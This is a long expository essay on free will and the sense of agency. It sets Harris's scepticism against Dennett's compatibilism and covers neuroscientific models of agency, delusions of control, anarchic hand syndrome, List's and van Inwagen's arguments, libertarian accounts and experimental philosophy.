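Most decisions involve more than waiting for a thought and acting on it. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, someone thinks of eating a taco, which reminds her that tacos are delicious, that they are expensive and that she is on a diet. She might well decide against it. She did not choose the idea, but it did not make her eat a taco. Even a meditator who sits still for an hour, watching impulses to get up come and go, is declining to act on them.

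Harris would say that when a dieter remembers her diet, that thought also comes to her unbidden. That is true, but it probably comes because she decided to lose weight. Dennett says that Harris ignores how a choice made now changes the brain in ways that affect later choices. Harris writes that events in his brain chose coffee over tea for him and that he could not influence them. Dennett replies that he could have influenced them beforehand, for instance by reminding himself to have tea, though not as they were taking effect. Similarly, a tennis player can practise her returns beforehand, but she can't change how she will return a serve once the ball is on its way.

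Harris seems to accept much of this. He says that the conscious witness can only watch decisions after they are made, but he agrees that planning and reasoning guide what people do. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Neuroscientist Sam Harris on Our Misconceptions About Free Will*, he writes that noticing the causes of our thoughts can give us "greater creative control" over our lives.

It also matters why a thought arrives. Eighteen comes to mind because someone is multiplying three by six, and she worked it out even though she could not see how. Dennett similarly argues that an intention caused by thoughts about the best course of action is as free as an intention could be. An intention that arose for no discernible reason would seem less like the person's own.

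Dennett also answers Harris's point about Cairo, using the example of a bridge player who wins a trick with her ace and never thinks of playing a low card. Harris would say she was not free to do what did not occur to her. Dennett compares her with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. Unlike the doll, the player could have thought of the low card, and played it, if the game had called for it. Similarly, if Harris had asked the woman for a city in Africa, Cairo might well have come to mind. Dennett sees a sign of control in the way her options depend on what she is trying to do, even though she cannot see how her mind finds them. Harris would reply that in the exact situation she was in, Cairo was not going to come to mind. Whether that matters is part of his dispute with Dennett about determinism.

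### Is there a distinctive experience of acting?

Harris and his critics mostly argue about what the experience of choosing shows, but philosophers also disagree about whether there is a distinct experience of acting. Both sides agree that a person who lifts her arm sees and feels it move and may have thoughts about moving it. In *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, Mylopoulos (2022) argues that action typically also comes with an experience that is not just a combination of familiar sensations and thoughts. This experience and action need not always occur together, since people can dream that they are flying, or sleepwalk without feeling that they are doing anything.

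Mylopoulos does not think that introspection can settle the matter. One person looks inward while acting and finds only sensations and thoughts, another finds a clear experience of being the agent, and neither can show that the other is wrong. This is also a problem for Harris if others who look as carefully as he does report feeling free.

Mylopoulos starts instead from the widely accepted point that lifting your own arm feels different from having someone else lift it, even if the arm moves the same way. The philosopher Jesse Prinz explains this by saying that only being moved has a special feeling. Thor Grünbaum accepts that acting has a feeling, but thinks it consists of intentions, perceptions, and expectations about what we will perceive.

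Terence Horgan tried to answer such sceptics with a thought experiment. He asks us to imagine an exact physical duplicate of a normal woman who has all the same sensations, but to whom every movement of her body seems just to happen, like the kick of a leg when a doctor taps the knee. If we can imagine her, he argues, ordinary people must have an experience that she lacks. Mylopoulos rejects the argument because a sceptic can also imagine the duplicate, by adding a feeling of being moved to ordinary experience without removing anything from it.

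Cases of anarchic hand syndrome also leave open whether people normally have an experience of doing. The neurologist Sergio Della Sala described having dinner with a patient, Mrs GP, whose left hand picked up leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth, then grabbed her brother's ice cream. She apologised and said that the hand had a mind of its own. The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks that she had lost the usual experience of doing. But on Prinz's view, she had gained a feeling of being moved, which would explain her remark equally well.

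Mylopoulos replies that Prinz's view is most plausible for simple movements like raising an arm. But people also flip omelettes and perform heart surgery, and it is hard to believe that a surgeon never experiences herself as acting and would notice only a loss of control. Even reaching for a mug takes an intention, attention and a series of motor commands that the senses help to guide, so Mylopoulos expects it to involve several kinds of experience. This makes Prinz's view less attractive but does not refute it, because the brain does many complicated things, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, without giving us a separate experience of each.

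Mylopoulos and Joshua Shepherd have distinguished six experiences that can accompany an action, including the experience that the action is one's own, the experience of controlling it, and the experience of libertarian freedom, the sense that one could have done otherwise even if everything up to that moment had been the same. Harris's exercise mainly challenges the experience of libertarian freedom. Ingram's practice may also weaken the experience that an action is one's own, since it trains people to see their intentions as things that happen. But a woman who had stopped believing that she could have picked Cairo would probably still feel the difference between lifting her arm and having a nurse lift it.

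## The view that the sense of agency is a useful but fallible measurement

Lifting your own arm feels different from having a nurse lift it. Many cognitive neuroscientists think this is because the brain estimates which events a person caused, much as it estimates how far away a tree is, and the feeling of agency is the result. Judging the tree's distance takes processing that nobody notices, and a painter can fool it, but the tree is usually about where it seems to be. If the feeling of agency works the same way, the brain constructs it, but it is still usually right.

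Wegner also thought the feeling was usually right, but he explained it mainly by the match between a person's thoughts and actions. The theories in this section add the signals the brain sends to its own muscles, a kind of evidence that no onlooker has.

### The comparator

In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz asked why the world looks still when we move our eyes, even though its image moves across the retina. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his answer was that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and cancels that shift before we become aware of it. When we gently nudge an eyeball with a fingertip, the brain sends no such command, so the world seems to jump.

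The comparator model extends this idea to movement in general. Suppose a woman tries to tickle her left palm with her right index finger.

1. Her motor cortex sends a command to the muscles that move the finger.
2. A copy of the command, known as an efference copy, goes to an internal model of how her body responds to commands.
3. The model predicts what the movement will feel like, including a light touch on her left palm at a certain moment.
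4. The finger moves, and nerves in the palm signal the actual touch.
5. Her brain subtracts the predicted touch from the actual one.
6. If almost nothing is left over, the brain registers the touch as her own doing. A large remainder is a sign that something else caused it.

The subtraction removes much of the sensation, so her own finger hardly tickles. When a friend strokes her palm, her brain has sent no command and has no prediction to subtract, so she feels the whole touch. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* adds that weakening predicted sensations makes unpredicted ones, which usually matter more, stand out. For example, she can still notice an insect landing on one of her hands while she rubs them together.

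The comparator is also fast, since the prediction is ready before the sensation arrives. Synofzik and colleagues think this is a serious advantage over theories on which people infer their agency after the event, because even a tiny delay in telling our own movements from outside ones would make the world look unstable. They also point out that crickets distinguish sensations they produce from external ones, and crickets probably lack the concepts to infer anything about their agency.

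But the first step is a motor command, not a conscious decision. The prediction would match the touch equally well if an unconscious process sent the command and the woman's conscious intention contributed nothing. The comparator could therefore very reliably detect whether she moved her finger without providing evidence for or against claim C, that conscious states do not cause actions.

### What the comparator leaves out

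When everything goes as predicted, the subtraction gives zero, and it is hard to see how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of doing something. We also experience the results of our actions, and often act in order to experience them. The Open Encyclopedia gives the example of a cook who makes a soufflé and then enjoys the taste, which she could hardly do if her brain had cancelled the taste.

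A match does not seem necessary for the feeling either. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe an experiment by Nielsen in which people drew while a mirror showed them someone else's hand. They took the hand for their own even when its movements did not match theirs.

Synofzik and colleagues also cite Wegner's "helping hands" experiment, in which participants kept their arms still while another person's arms moved in place of theirs, so there was no motor command to copy. They say that the participants felt a high degree of agency over the other person's arms, but the ratings were low. The experiment shows that other evidence can produce a weak sense of agency without a motor command, but not that it can replace the command.

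Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, argue that researchers have confused two kinds of sense of agency that the comparator might explain. A darts player has a sense of agency over the movement of her arm and another over where the dart lands. The comparator model came from studies of the first kind, but the standard experiments, in which pressing a key produces a tone, measure only the second. They also propose a simpler explanation of the first kind, that the motor command might produce the feeling without any comparison. This would avoid having to explain how a zero could produce an experience, because a command is a signal.

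In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed that the sense of agency arises in two steps. First, the brain weighs several indicators, including the comparator's result, to produce the feeling of agency. Second, the person may use that feeling to form a judgement of agency. Suppose a woman flips a switch and the hall light comes on. She feels that she turned it on, but then she sees her husband at the other switch and is no longer sure. Her doubt comes from knowing that either switch can turn on the light, and the comparator doesn't use that knowledge.

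Didion and colleagues found the opposite mismatch between the feeling and the judgment of agency. Their participants pressed a key to give a computer an instruction, the computer acted on it, and an outcome followed. The experimenters measured the feeling of agency by how close together in time the events seemed. By this measure, participants felt agency over the computer's action but not over the final outcome. When asked, though, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. The result depends on the time measure, and researchers disagree about whether that measures agency at all.

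### Weighing the evidence

To explain how much weight the brain gives each indicator of who did something, Synofzik and colleagues draw on research into how people combine sight and touch to perceive objects. They call these indicators cues. Some cues, such as the predicted sensation, are available before the action, and others, such as the sight of its result, come afterwards. On their account, the brain gives more weight to the cues that are more reliable in the situation.

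The usual way of making this precise is to weight each cue by the inverse of its variance. The noise in a cue, written σ, is the typical size of its random errors, and the variance is σ². With two cues, the weight of the first is

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and the second gets the rest. If the cues' errors are independent, no other weighting gives a less noisy average.

For example, a woman might move her hand straight ahead under a screen that hides it. A cursor on the screen is supposed to show her hand's path, but an experimenter has secretly rotated the path 10 degrees to the right. Her internal prediction is that her hand is at 0 degrees, but the cursor shows it at 10.

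If the prediction has a noise of 1 degree and the screen a noise of 2, the inverse variances are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Her best estimate is then that her hand went 2 degrees to the right. The cursor is 8 degrees away from that, so she may well suspect that something is interfering with it.

If the noise in her prediction rises to 4 degrees, its inverse variance falls to 0.0625, and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. She then estimates that her hand went 8 degrees to the right, only 2 degrees from the cursor, so she will probably mistake the cursor's path, including the turn the experimenter made, for her own.

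The same rule that misleads her here makes her more accurate when nobody is tampering with the screen. Averaging reduces the noise to about 0.9 degrees in the first case and 1.8 in the second, which is less than the noise in either cue alone. She goes wrong only when a cue she has good reason to trust is off in a consistent direction, as in many visual illusions.

A noisy prediction can also make her disown her movements. Suppose the cursor is accurate. Her prediction will be off by 4 degrees or more about once in 16,000 movements if its noise is 1 degree, and about once in three if its noise is 4 degrees. If she gives the screen its proper weight, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to less than 1 and does little harm. But if she compares her prediction with what happened as though it were still reliable, she will often find a mismatch and feel that something else moved her hand.

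The formula does not specify when to stop averaging. If the cursor went left and her hand went right, she should conclude that the two movements had different causes, not that her hand went somewhere in between. So a full theory also needs a rule for deciding whether two cues are about the same event.

An experiment by Gentsch and colleagues, which Synofzik and colleagues describe, gives the theory some support. Participants pressed a key and then saw an arrow pointing up or down. Before each arrow, a prime (a brief hint) either agreed or conflicted with it. The prime affected how strongly people judged the key to have caused the arrow when the key predicted the arrow's direction only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, but not when it predicted the direction 75 per cent of the time. People seem to have relied on the outside hint only when they could not predict the arrow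 from their own keypress.

The brain recordings from the same experiment fit the theory less well. The experimenters treated an early cortical response to the arrow as a sign of the feeling of agency, and the prime changed this response whether or not the key was a good predictor. Synofzik and colleagues reply that the response may reflect only one of the cues and not the feeling. They could be right, but they offered this explanation after the result. In 2013 they described the evidence for their framework as limited and preliminary, and they did not know whether the weights shift gradually, as the formula requires, or switch at some threshold.

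### Delusions of control

Some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else controls what they do, and some name the controller, such as a neighbour or the devil. A patient quoted in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* said, "It is my hand and arm which move", but described picking up a pen with fingers that the patient did not control. The patient recognised the hand as their own but lacked a sense of agency over its movement.

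On the comparator model, these patients' brains predict the results of their movements badly, so their own actions surprise them. *Action prediction in psychosis* links this to the tickling example, since bad predictions would also fail to weaken the sensations that patients cause themselves.

Some evidence supports this. Synofzik and colleagues report an experiment that distorted what patients saw of their own movements. The patients' internal predictions were less precise than other people's, and the less precise they were, the more severe the delusions of influence. The patients also relied more on what they saw, as the formula implies. Hauser and colleagues asked participants to judge whether they had produced a sequence of sounds on a drum pad. Patients, and people who seemed to be in an early stage of psychosis, relied more on outside cues than healthy people did. Mareike Kardinal reported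 a study in which Manuel Roth and colleagues found that disorders of agency in schizophrenia are associated with an impaired perception of how closely an effect follows an action.

These are correlations, and the illness could affect both prediction and belief without one causing the other. Synofzik and colleagues ask why people with damage to the cerebellum or the parietal lobe, whose predictions may also be imprecise, don't develop delusions of agency. Perhaps their reasoning is intact, so they can notice that a movement felt odd without concluding that someone else caused it.

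Cue integration explains better than the comparator alone why patients make errors in both directions. Some feel that other people control their actions, while others feel responsible for events they had nothing to do with. A person who can't rely on her internal predictions has to depend on outside cues. She will feel too much agency if a misleading cue suggests that she caused something, and too little if useful cues are missing.

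It may also explain what the delusions are about. They mostly concern shameful or harmful actions, such as hurting someone or causing an accident, and rarely ordinary ones like brushing one's teeth. Synofzik and colleagues suggest that how good or bad an outcome feels is a cue, and that patients give it too much weight. Healthy people's perception of their own actions also depends somewhat on whether the result is good or bad.

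Allowing emotions, beliefs and attention to change the weights makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because almost any mistake will fit some set of weights. The distorted-vision experiment is more convincing than the explanation of guilty delusions because it measured how imprecise patients' predictions were rather than inferring it from the delusions.

### Anarchic hand

People with anarchic hand syndrome, like Mrs GP with her brother's ice cream, also feel that they do not control one of their own movements. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020) stress in *Alien limb syndrome* that this is a different problem. These patients keep a normal sense of agency over their other actions and do not believe an outside force is moving the hand.

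Patients with anarchic hand seem to be right that they aren't controlling the hand's movements. Mrs GP did not want the ice cream that her hand took, so her feeling that she wasn't the one taking it was accurate as far as her intentions went. If the sense of agency is a measurement, hers was working properly and had detected a fault somewhere else. A patient with delusions of control, by contrast, makes an ordinary movement for her own reasons and feels that she didn't.

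Her case is hard for a simple comparator model to explain. The hand cannot move without motor commands, and it reaches for things competently. If copying the command and checking the result were enough to produce a sense of agency, she should have felt that she was moving the hand. One reply is that the damage also disconnects the part of the brain that makes the prediction. Another is that the feeling depends on whether the movement fits the person's intentions, as well as on whether the brain commanded it.

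Wolpe and colleagues take the second approach. They start from the idea that seeing an apple automatically prepares the brain to reach for it. Usually the person doesn't reach unless she is hungry and the apple is hers to eat. Areas near the middle of the frontal lobes, especially the supplementary motor area, help to regulate how strongly the brain holds to its expectation of grasping the apple. If damage cuts off this regulation, the expectation becomes too precise and overrides everything else, and the hand reaches out. The movement feels alien because it conflicts with the person's intentions, which are unaffected by the damage.

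On these theories, delusions of control come from predictions about movement that are too imprecise, and anarchic hand comes from predictions that are too precise. Wolpe and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for why people with one form of frontotemporal dementia may grab at objects without finding it strange. The disease damages the higher levels where intentions are represented, so the grabbing has less to conflict with.

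The brain imaging evidence fits this account but is limited. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned one patient during intended and unwanted movements of the left hand. Both kinds of movement activated a similar network, including the motor and premotor cortex, but only the unwanted ones activated the right inferior frontal gyrus, an area towards the front of the brain. With only one patient, the study cannot show whether that activity produces the alien feeling, is part of an attempt to stop the hand, or does something else.

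The symptoms also vary more than a single mechanism would suggest. *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome* covers 30 patients with a degenerative disease that often causes the condition. Twenty-five reported at least one symptom, ranging from unwanted movements to changes in whether the limb felt like theirs. Wolpe and colleagues say their theory still needs testing, and suggest checking whether damage further forward in the frontal lobes leads to longer and more complex movements.

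### Judging how much control one has

If the sense of control is a measurement, interfering with the brain should be able to make it more or less accurate. Petrova (2026), in *Brain stimulation technique alters human perception of physical control*, reports that researchers were able to improve or impair people's ability to detect outside interference in a computer task by electrically and magnetically stimulating a region on the right side of the brain.

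A University of Oxford study looked at a slower kind of judgement. Someone playing a new game has to learn over many moves whether her choices affect the result, and the answer may change. *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control* (2026) presents the study as identifying how the brain distinguishes the consequences of our own actions from circumstances beyond our control.

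Liu, Spiering and colleagues (2026), in *Two prefrontal-subcortical circuits estimate controllability and reflect its impact on learning*, scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging and briefly disrupted brain activity with magnetic pulses. They found that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area high up near the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked people's confidence in each decision. It then interacted with the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, to estimate how much control people had and whether that had changed.

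Keeping a record of confidence helps the brain tell whether a bad result came from a mistake or a lack of control. If the player was unsure of her move, she may have chosen badly, but if she was sure of it, it is more likely that her choices have little effect on the result.

When Liu and colleagues disrupted the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, people became worse at learning how much control they had. This is better evidence than the scans alone because it shows that the area contributes to the estimate of control, rather than just being active at the same time.

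They also found a second circuit, related to how people use the estimate. When people's estimates of their control differed, so did their brains' responses to outcomes, including in midbrain areas associated with dopamine and in a separate part of the prefrontal cortex that helps link results to the choices behind them. This part of the evidence is correlational, but it makes sense that someone who thinks she has no control should learn less from a result, since the result is weak evidence of whether she chose well.

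The participants estimated how much outcomes depended on their choices, so the study is more about judgements of control than the feeling of moving a hand. The study also doesn't show why they made those choices. Someone could correctly learn that her choices affect the game even if, as Harris believes, she has no say in which choices occur to her.

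## The view that agency and free will are real capacities

Harris denies that people have free will because they have no say in which thoughts occur to them. Most philosophers think that free will does not require this. Dennett reports in *Reflections on "Free Will"* (2014), the first version of his review of Harris's book, that just over 59 per cent of philosophers in a 2009 survey were compatibilists. Another 13 per cent were libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), who believe that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Only 12 per cent were hard determinists, who think that determinism leaves no room for free will.

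### What a person with free will can do

Nahmias (2012), in *Defining free will away*, defines free will as the capacities for conscious deliberation, planning and self-control, together with the opportunity to use them. Children acquire these capacities gradually, and a brain disorder can weaken them, so free will comes in degrees. Nahmias expects science to show that people have less of it than they tend to think, but not that they have none.

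A person with these capacities can respond to reasons. The woman reaching for her cup would stop if a colleague told her the milk had gone off, whereas a sleepwalker making the same movement would probably carry on. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that judges rely on this kind of difference when they distinguish a premeditated crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes. They don't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature, or whether he controlled everything that formed his character.

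Responding to reasons does not always take conscious thought. Dennett says "thank you" out of habit, unaware of the events in his brain that make him say it. He still counts it as a free action, because he would override the habit if he had a reason to.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that free will also depends on how people regard their own desires. In a 1971 essay he compared two drug addicts. One wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and he feels defeated by it when he gives in. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although his addiction would have made him take it anyway. Critics asked why a desire about a desire should count as more truly one's own than the craving itself, since a person could have picked up either one by accident.

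People can also act now to influence what they will do later. Someone who clears her house of sweets on Monday will probably not eat dessert on Thursday. Harris accepts this, but says she cannot know why she managed it this Monday and not the week before. Dennett replies that she may know exactly what train of thought led her to do it.

Hardly anyone disputes that people have these abilities. Harris's objection, which Nahmias quotes, is that they "have nothing to do with free will".

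### Christian List's three conditions

The philosopher Christian List defends a kind of free will closer to the one Harris has in mind, because List thinks free will requires being able to do otherwise. He sets three conditions that he considers jointly necessary and sufficient for it.

- **Intentional agency:** the person can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** she has more than one course of action open to her.
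- **Causal control:** her intentions make the difference to what she does.

Some philosophers, including Patricia and Paul Churchland, think that neuroscience will replace explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, which would undermine the first condition. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) responds with the example of a taxi driver who takes you where you asked to go. We can explain this by seeing the driver as someone with goals and beliefs, but would have no idea how to if we thought of him only as a collection of cells. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, which is also why we believe in electrons. A future neuroscience could in principle do without intentions, but no such neuroscience exists yet.

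*Why Free Will Is Real*, Graham's (2020) review of List's book of the same name, explains that the threat to causal control comes from an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. According to this argument, as in the traditional argument for epiphenomenalism, the intention plays no part in causing the movement because a physical cause is already sufficient.

List replies that "cause" can mean two things. A cause can be a condition that guarantees the effect, and an event can have several of those. Or it can be what makes the difference, so that the effect happens if the cause is present and not if it is absent. LSE Business Review's *Why Free Will is Real* (2020) describes his example of a glass that breaks because the water in it boils. If the water had not boiled, the glass would not have broken. But if the molecules had been arranged slightly differently, the water would still have boiled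 and broken the glass. So the difference-making cause was the boiling rather than the exact arrangement of the molecules.

By the same test, the woman's intention to drink made the difference to her reaching, because many slightly different patterns of brain activity would have amounted to the same intention. This weakens one traditional reason for accepting claim C, that conscious states do not cause actions, but it does not refute the claim. List does not think that free will requires consciousness, and an unconscious intention could also pass his test.

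### Could she have had tea?

Determinism seems to rule out alternative possibilities. The best-known argument for this is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which Cyr and Gilley (2025) set out in *No Easy Compatibilism*. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be the statement that the woman drinks coffee at eleven. N before a statement means that the statement is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. □ means "necessarily", and the arrow means "if … then".

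The argument uses two rules. Rule Alpha is that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Rule Beta is that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether p → q, then nobody has a choice about q.

1. □((P and L) → Q). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P → (L → Q)). This is step 1 rewritten.
3. N(P → (L → Q)), from step 2 by Rule Alpha.
4. NP. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
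5. N(L → Q), from steps 3 and 4 by Rule Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NQ, from steps 5 and 6 by Rule Beta.

If determinism is true, a woman who drank coffee had no choice about drinking it, and the same is true of everything anyone does. Hard determinists add that determinism is true and that free will requires having a choice.

The philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with the rules in van Inwagen's argument. Together, the rules imply that if someone has no choice about either of two facts, they have no choice about both being true. If nobody tosses a coin, it doesn't land heads, and nobody has a choice about that fact because tossing the coin wouldn't guarantee heads. The same goes for tails. But people do have a choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails, because they could toss it. Van Inwagen revised the argument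 in response.

Most compatibilists who reject the argument reject step 4 or step 6. Some say the woman could have had tea, though if she had, the distant past would have been different. Others say the laws would have been slightly different. Neither group thinks she could change the past or break a law. They mean that when we ask what she could have done, we need not hold everything else exactly as it was. Cyr and Gilley think this is a drawback, because most people take the past to limit what they can do now.

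Dennett thinks that when people say someone could have acted differently, they routinely allow the conditions to vary without noticing. The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it with conditions precisely as they were. He added that further experiments might confirm this. Dennett points out that they could not, because in any further putt the green would be a little drier or Austin a little more tired. Because the conditions would vary, holing nine of ten similar putts would show that Austin had the ability. Similarly, a car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also do 80, but not with the accelerator exactly where it is.

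Harris accepts that this is how to assess a golfer. But he distinguishes Austin's general ability from whether Austin could have holed that particular putt, and thinks he could not have, given the state of his brain and the green. If Austin missed because he did not try hard enough, he could not have tried harder either. Dennett thinks this sense of "could" never matters in real life, whereas Harris thinks it matters when we blame someone.

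Some compatibilists have said that "she could have had tea" means only that she would have had tea if she had tried. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) objects that a person with a deep obsession might succeed if she tried something else but be psychologically incapable of trying. Dennett's test handles this case better, since an obsessive person would do the same thing no matter how the circumstances varied.

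### List's two levels

List accepts that only one future is physically possible if determinism is true, but he denies that only one action is therefore possible for the agent. He thinks that whether an action is possible for someone is a question for psychology, and a psychological description leaves out most of the physical detail.

Suppose that just before eleven the woman's brain and surroundings could be in any of four physical states, a, b, c or d, which all correspond to the same psychological state. In each, she wants a hot drink, has coffee and tea in front of her and has not decided. Under the laws of physics, a and b lead to her drinking coffee, and c and d lead to her drinking tea. Her psychological state therefore leaves two futures possible, even though each physical state allows only one.

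List generalises this with a function σ that assigns a psychological state to each physical state, and can assign the same psychological state to several physical states. A history is a sequence of states over time. One history is accessible from another at time t if the two are identical up to t. An action is possible for the agent at t if she performs it in some psychological history that is accessible at t. Even if physical histories never branch, the psychological histories that σ produces from them can.

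The mathematics is correct, but Cyr and Gilley argue that it does not give the woman a real alternative. If the actual state was a, she was going to drink coffee and could have had tea only if the state had been c or d, which would have required a different past. They compare her to a video game player whose screen seems to leave two outcomes open. If the player learned that the code allowed only one, she would be right to conclude that she had no alternative. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List, like other compatibilists, must give up the fixity of the past or of the laws after all.

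List has argued elsewhere that van Inwagen's argument makes a category mistake by mixing physical descriptions with claims about what agents can choose. Cyr and Gilley reply that it makes sense to say that someone has a choice about a physical fact, such as whether there is an electron in a particle collider. They seem right. A description of a tossed coin that leaves out its speed and spin also allows two futures, but nobody thinks this gives the coin a choice. List would say that explaining people, unlike coins, requires treating them as choosing. But an economist may need to list only the options a shopper considers, whether or not the past leaves them open. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, also argues that List's account does not rule out the most plausible form of incompatibilism.

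One can hold that "possible" has more than one meaning without accepting List's levels. In Knowles's *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, the compatibilist's point is that what counts as possible depends on context. The philosopher David Lewis remarked that he could speak Finnish, compared with an ape, but that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. Perhaps the woman could have had tea in the sense relevant to praise and blame, but not in the sense a physicist would use. Incompatibilists would have to show that blame requires the physicist's sense.

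### Must people be the authors of their own thoughts?

Another argument against free will does not rely on determinism at all. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues roughly as follows.

1. People do what they do because of the way they are, including their characters, desires and beliefs.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they would have to be ultimately responsible for the way they are.
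3. For that, they would have to have chosen to be that way, and they would have made that choice because of the way they already were.
4. They would then have to be ultimately responsible for the way they already were, and so on back to a time before they could choose anything.
5. So nobody is ultimately responsible for anything they do.

Adding chance does not help, because people are no more responsible for random events that shaped them than for inevitable ones.

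Dennett accepts the conclusion. Ultimate responsibility would require people to have created themselves, which is nonsense, and he thinks partial responsibility is enough. Elsewhere he compares this kind of reasoning to a supposed proof that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal mother, so any mammal would need an infinite line of mammal ancestors, and there has not been time for one. The mistake is to ignore gradual change. Similarly, an infant has no free will and a normal adult does, though there may be no moment when it first appears.

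Harris replies that whatever self-control a four-year-old first acquires must come from her genes and environment, and so from causes that have nothing to do with her freedom. He adds that everything she later makes of herself depends on that self-control. Dennett agrees that people are lucky to start with the capacities they have, but he thinks they can take some of the credit for maintaining and improving them.

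Harris and Dennett agree that chance cannot make people free and that a psychopath differs from a person with normal self-control. They disagree about whether to call such self-control "free will". Harris compares compatibilists to people who find that everyone believes in Atlantis and reassure them that it exists and is the island of Sicily. Sicily is real, but it is not the advanced civilisation that believers think sank into the sea.

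Dennett compares free will to the sun. People used to think of the sun as the bright thing that goes round the earth, and when they found out that it doesn't, they did not conclude that there was no sun. Harris replies that free will resembles the sun's supposed journey round the earth, which was an illusion. They disagree about whether free will requires being the uncaused source of one's thoughts or people only mistakenly believe that it does, and each assumes his own answer in his comparison.

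Harris says that thoughts arise "unauthored", and Dennett asks what an authored thought would look like. He has a good argument that authorship cannot require choosing a thought before thinking it. If it did, nobody would ever have been the author of anything, including Harris of his book *Free Will*. We call a writer the author of a book if it came from her knowledge, effort and judgement, whatever produced those, and it is hard to see why thoughts should have to meet a higher standard.

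This does not settle what people deserve. Pereboom, a philosopher who is sceptical about free will, agrees in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (Pereboom, 2017) that people could shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways if determinism were true, but he denies that this kind of control would make them deserve blame. Harris thinks it is irrational to hate someone once we fully understand how he came to be the way he is, though we may still have to lock him up. Dennett defends punishment by its benefits to society and compares it to red and yellow cards in football, which are fair even though some players had a worse upbringing than others. His argument supports having rules and enforcing them, but it gives us little reason to hate the people who break them.

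### Choices that nothing settles in advance

Libertarians agree with van Inwagen that determinism would rule out free will, and they think some choices are undetermined. Physics does not exclude this. Many physicists take quantum mechanics to show that some events are random, though it has deterministic interpretations.

The most influential account is Robert Kane's. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, explains its basics and argues that Harris's rejection of libertarianism is ill-informed. Kane's standard example is a businesswoman who sees an attack in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane thinks this conflict could magnify small indeterminacies in her brain, so that nothing settles beforehand what she will do. On his account, choices like this shape her character, so her later actions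 can be her own even if her character determines them.

Opponents object that the outcome would be a matter of luck. Suppose we replayed the moment a thousand times, with the same woman, thoughts and effort, and she stopped to help in half of the replays. Nothing about her would explain why she stopped this time. Praising her would seem like praising her for the result of a coin toss. Alfred Mele calls this the luck problem.

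Kane replies that a person torn between two choices is trying to do both things at once, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do for her own reasons. He compares her to a man who tries to smash a glass table and might fail because of a random event in the nerves of his arm. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have. Dennett makes a similar point about chance with a story about someone who saves the world by answering three questions correctly. A random quantum event determines whether she must use buttons or pedals for each answer, so nobody could have predicted her movements, but she still deserves the credit.

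These examples show that chance need not remove control, but not that it adds any. The man is responsible for breaking the table because he was trying to break it, and the person who saves the world is responsible because she knew the answers. Both explanations would hold equally well if determinism were true. Kane most needs the claim that the woman controls which of her two efforts succeeds, and the luck objection is strongest against that claim.

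The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives a more biological account in his 2023 book *Free Agents*. He thinks that physical laws leave the future partly open, that nervous systems are noisy, and that evolution has produced organisms that exploit this. Random activity can suggest new options, and the organism then chooses among them according to its goals and what things mean to it. Much of the luck therefore comes before the choice, where it is harmless. It may be chance whether Cairo or Tokyo comes to mind, but the person's reasons still bear on which one she picks. Compatibilists could accept most of this, but they don't need Mitchell's view that the organism as a whole settles what the physics of its parts leaves open.

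### What ordinary people think

Harris says that compatibilists defend a kind of free will that most people do not think they have, and experiments can test this. In 2005 Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner asked people to imagine a supercomputer that could deduce the entire future from the state of the world and the laws of nature. Years before a man called Jeremy is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank, and he does. About three-quarters of participants said that he robbed it of his own free will. According to Dennett, between 60 and 80 per cent gave compatibilist answers across the study. Harris doubts that the participants understood what determinism implied, and notes that Nahmias and his colleagues had the same worry.

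In a 2007 study, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two universes to participants. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions. More than 90 per cent of participants thought that our universe is more like B. When some participants were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no. Others read about a man in Universe A who burns down his house, killing his wife and three children, so that he can be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said that he was fully responsible.

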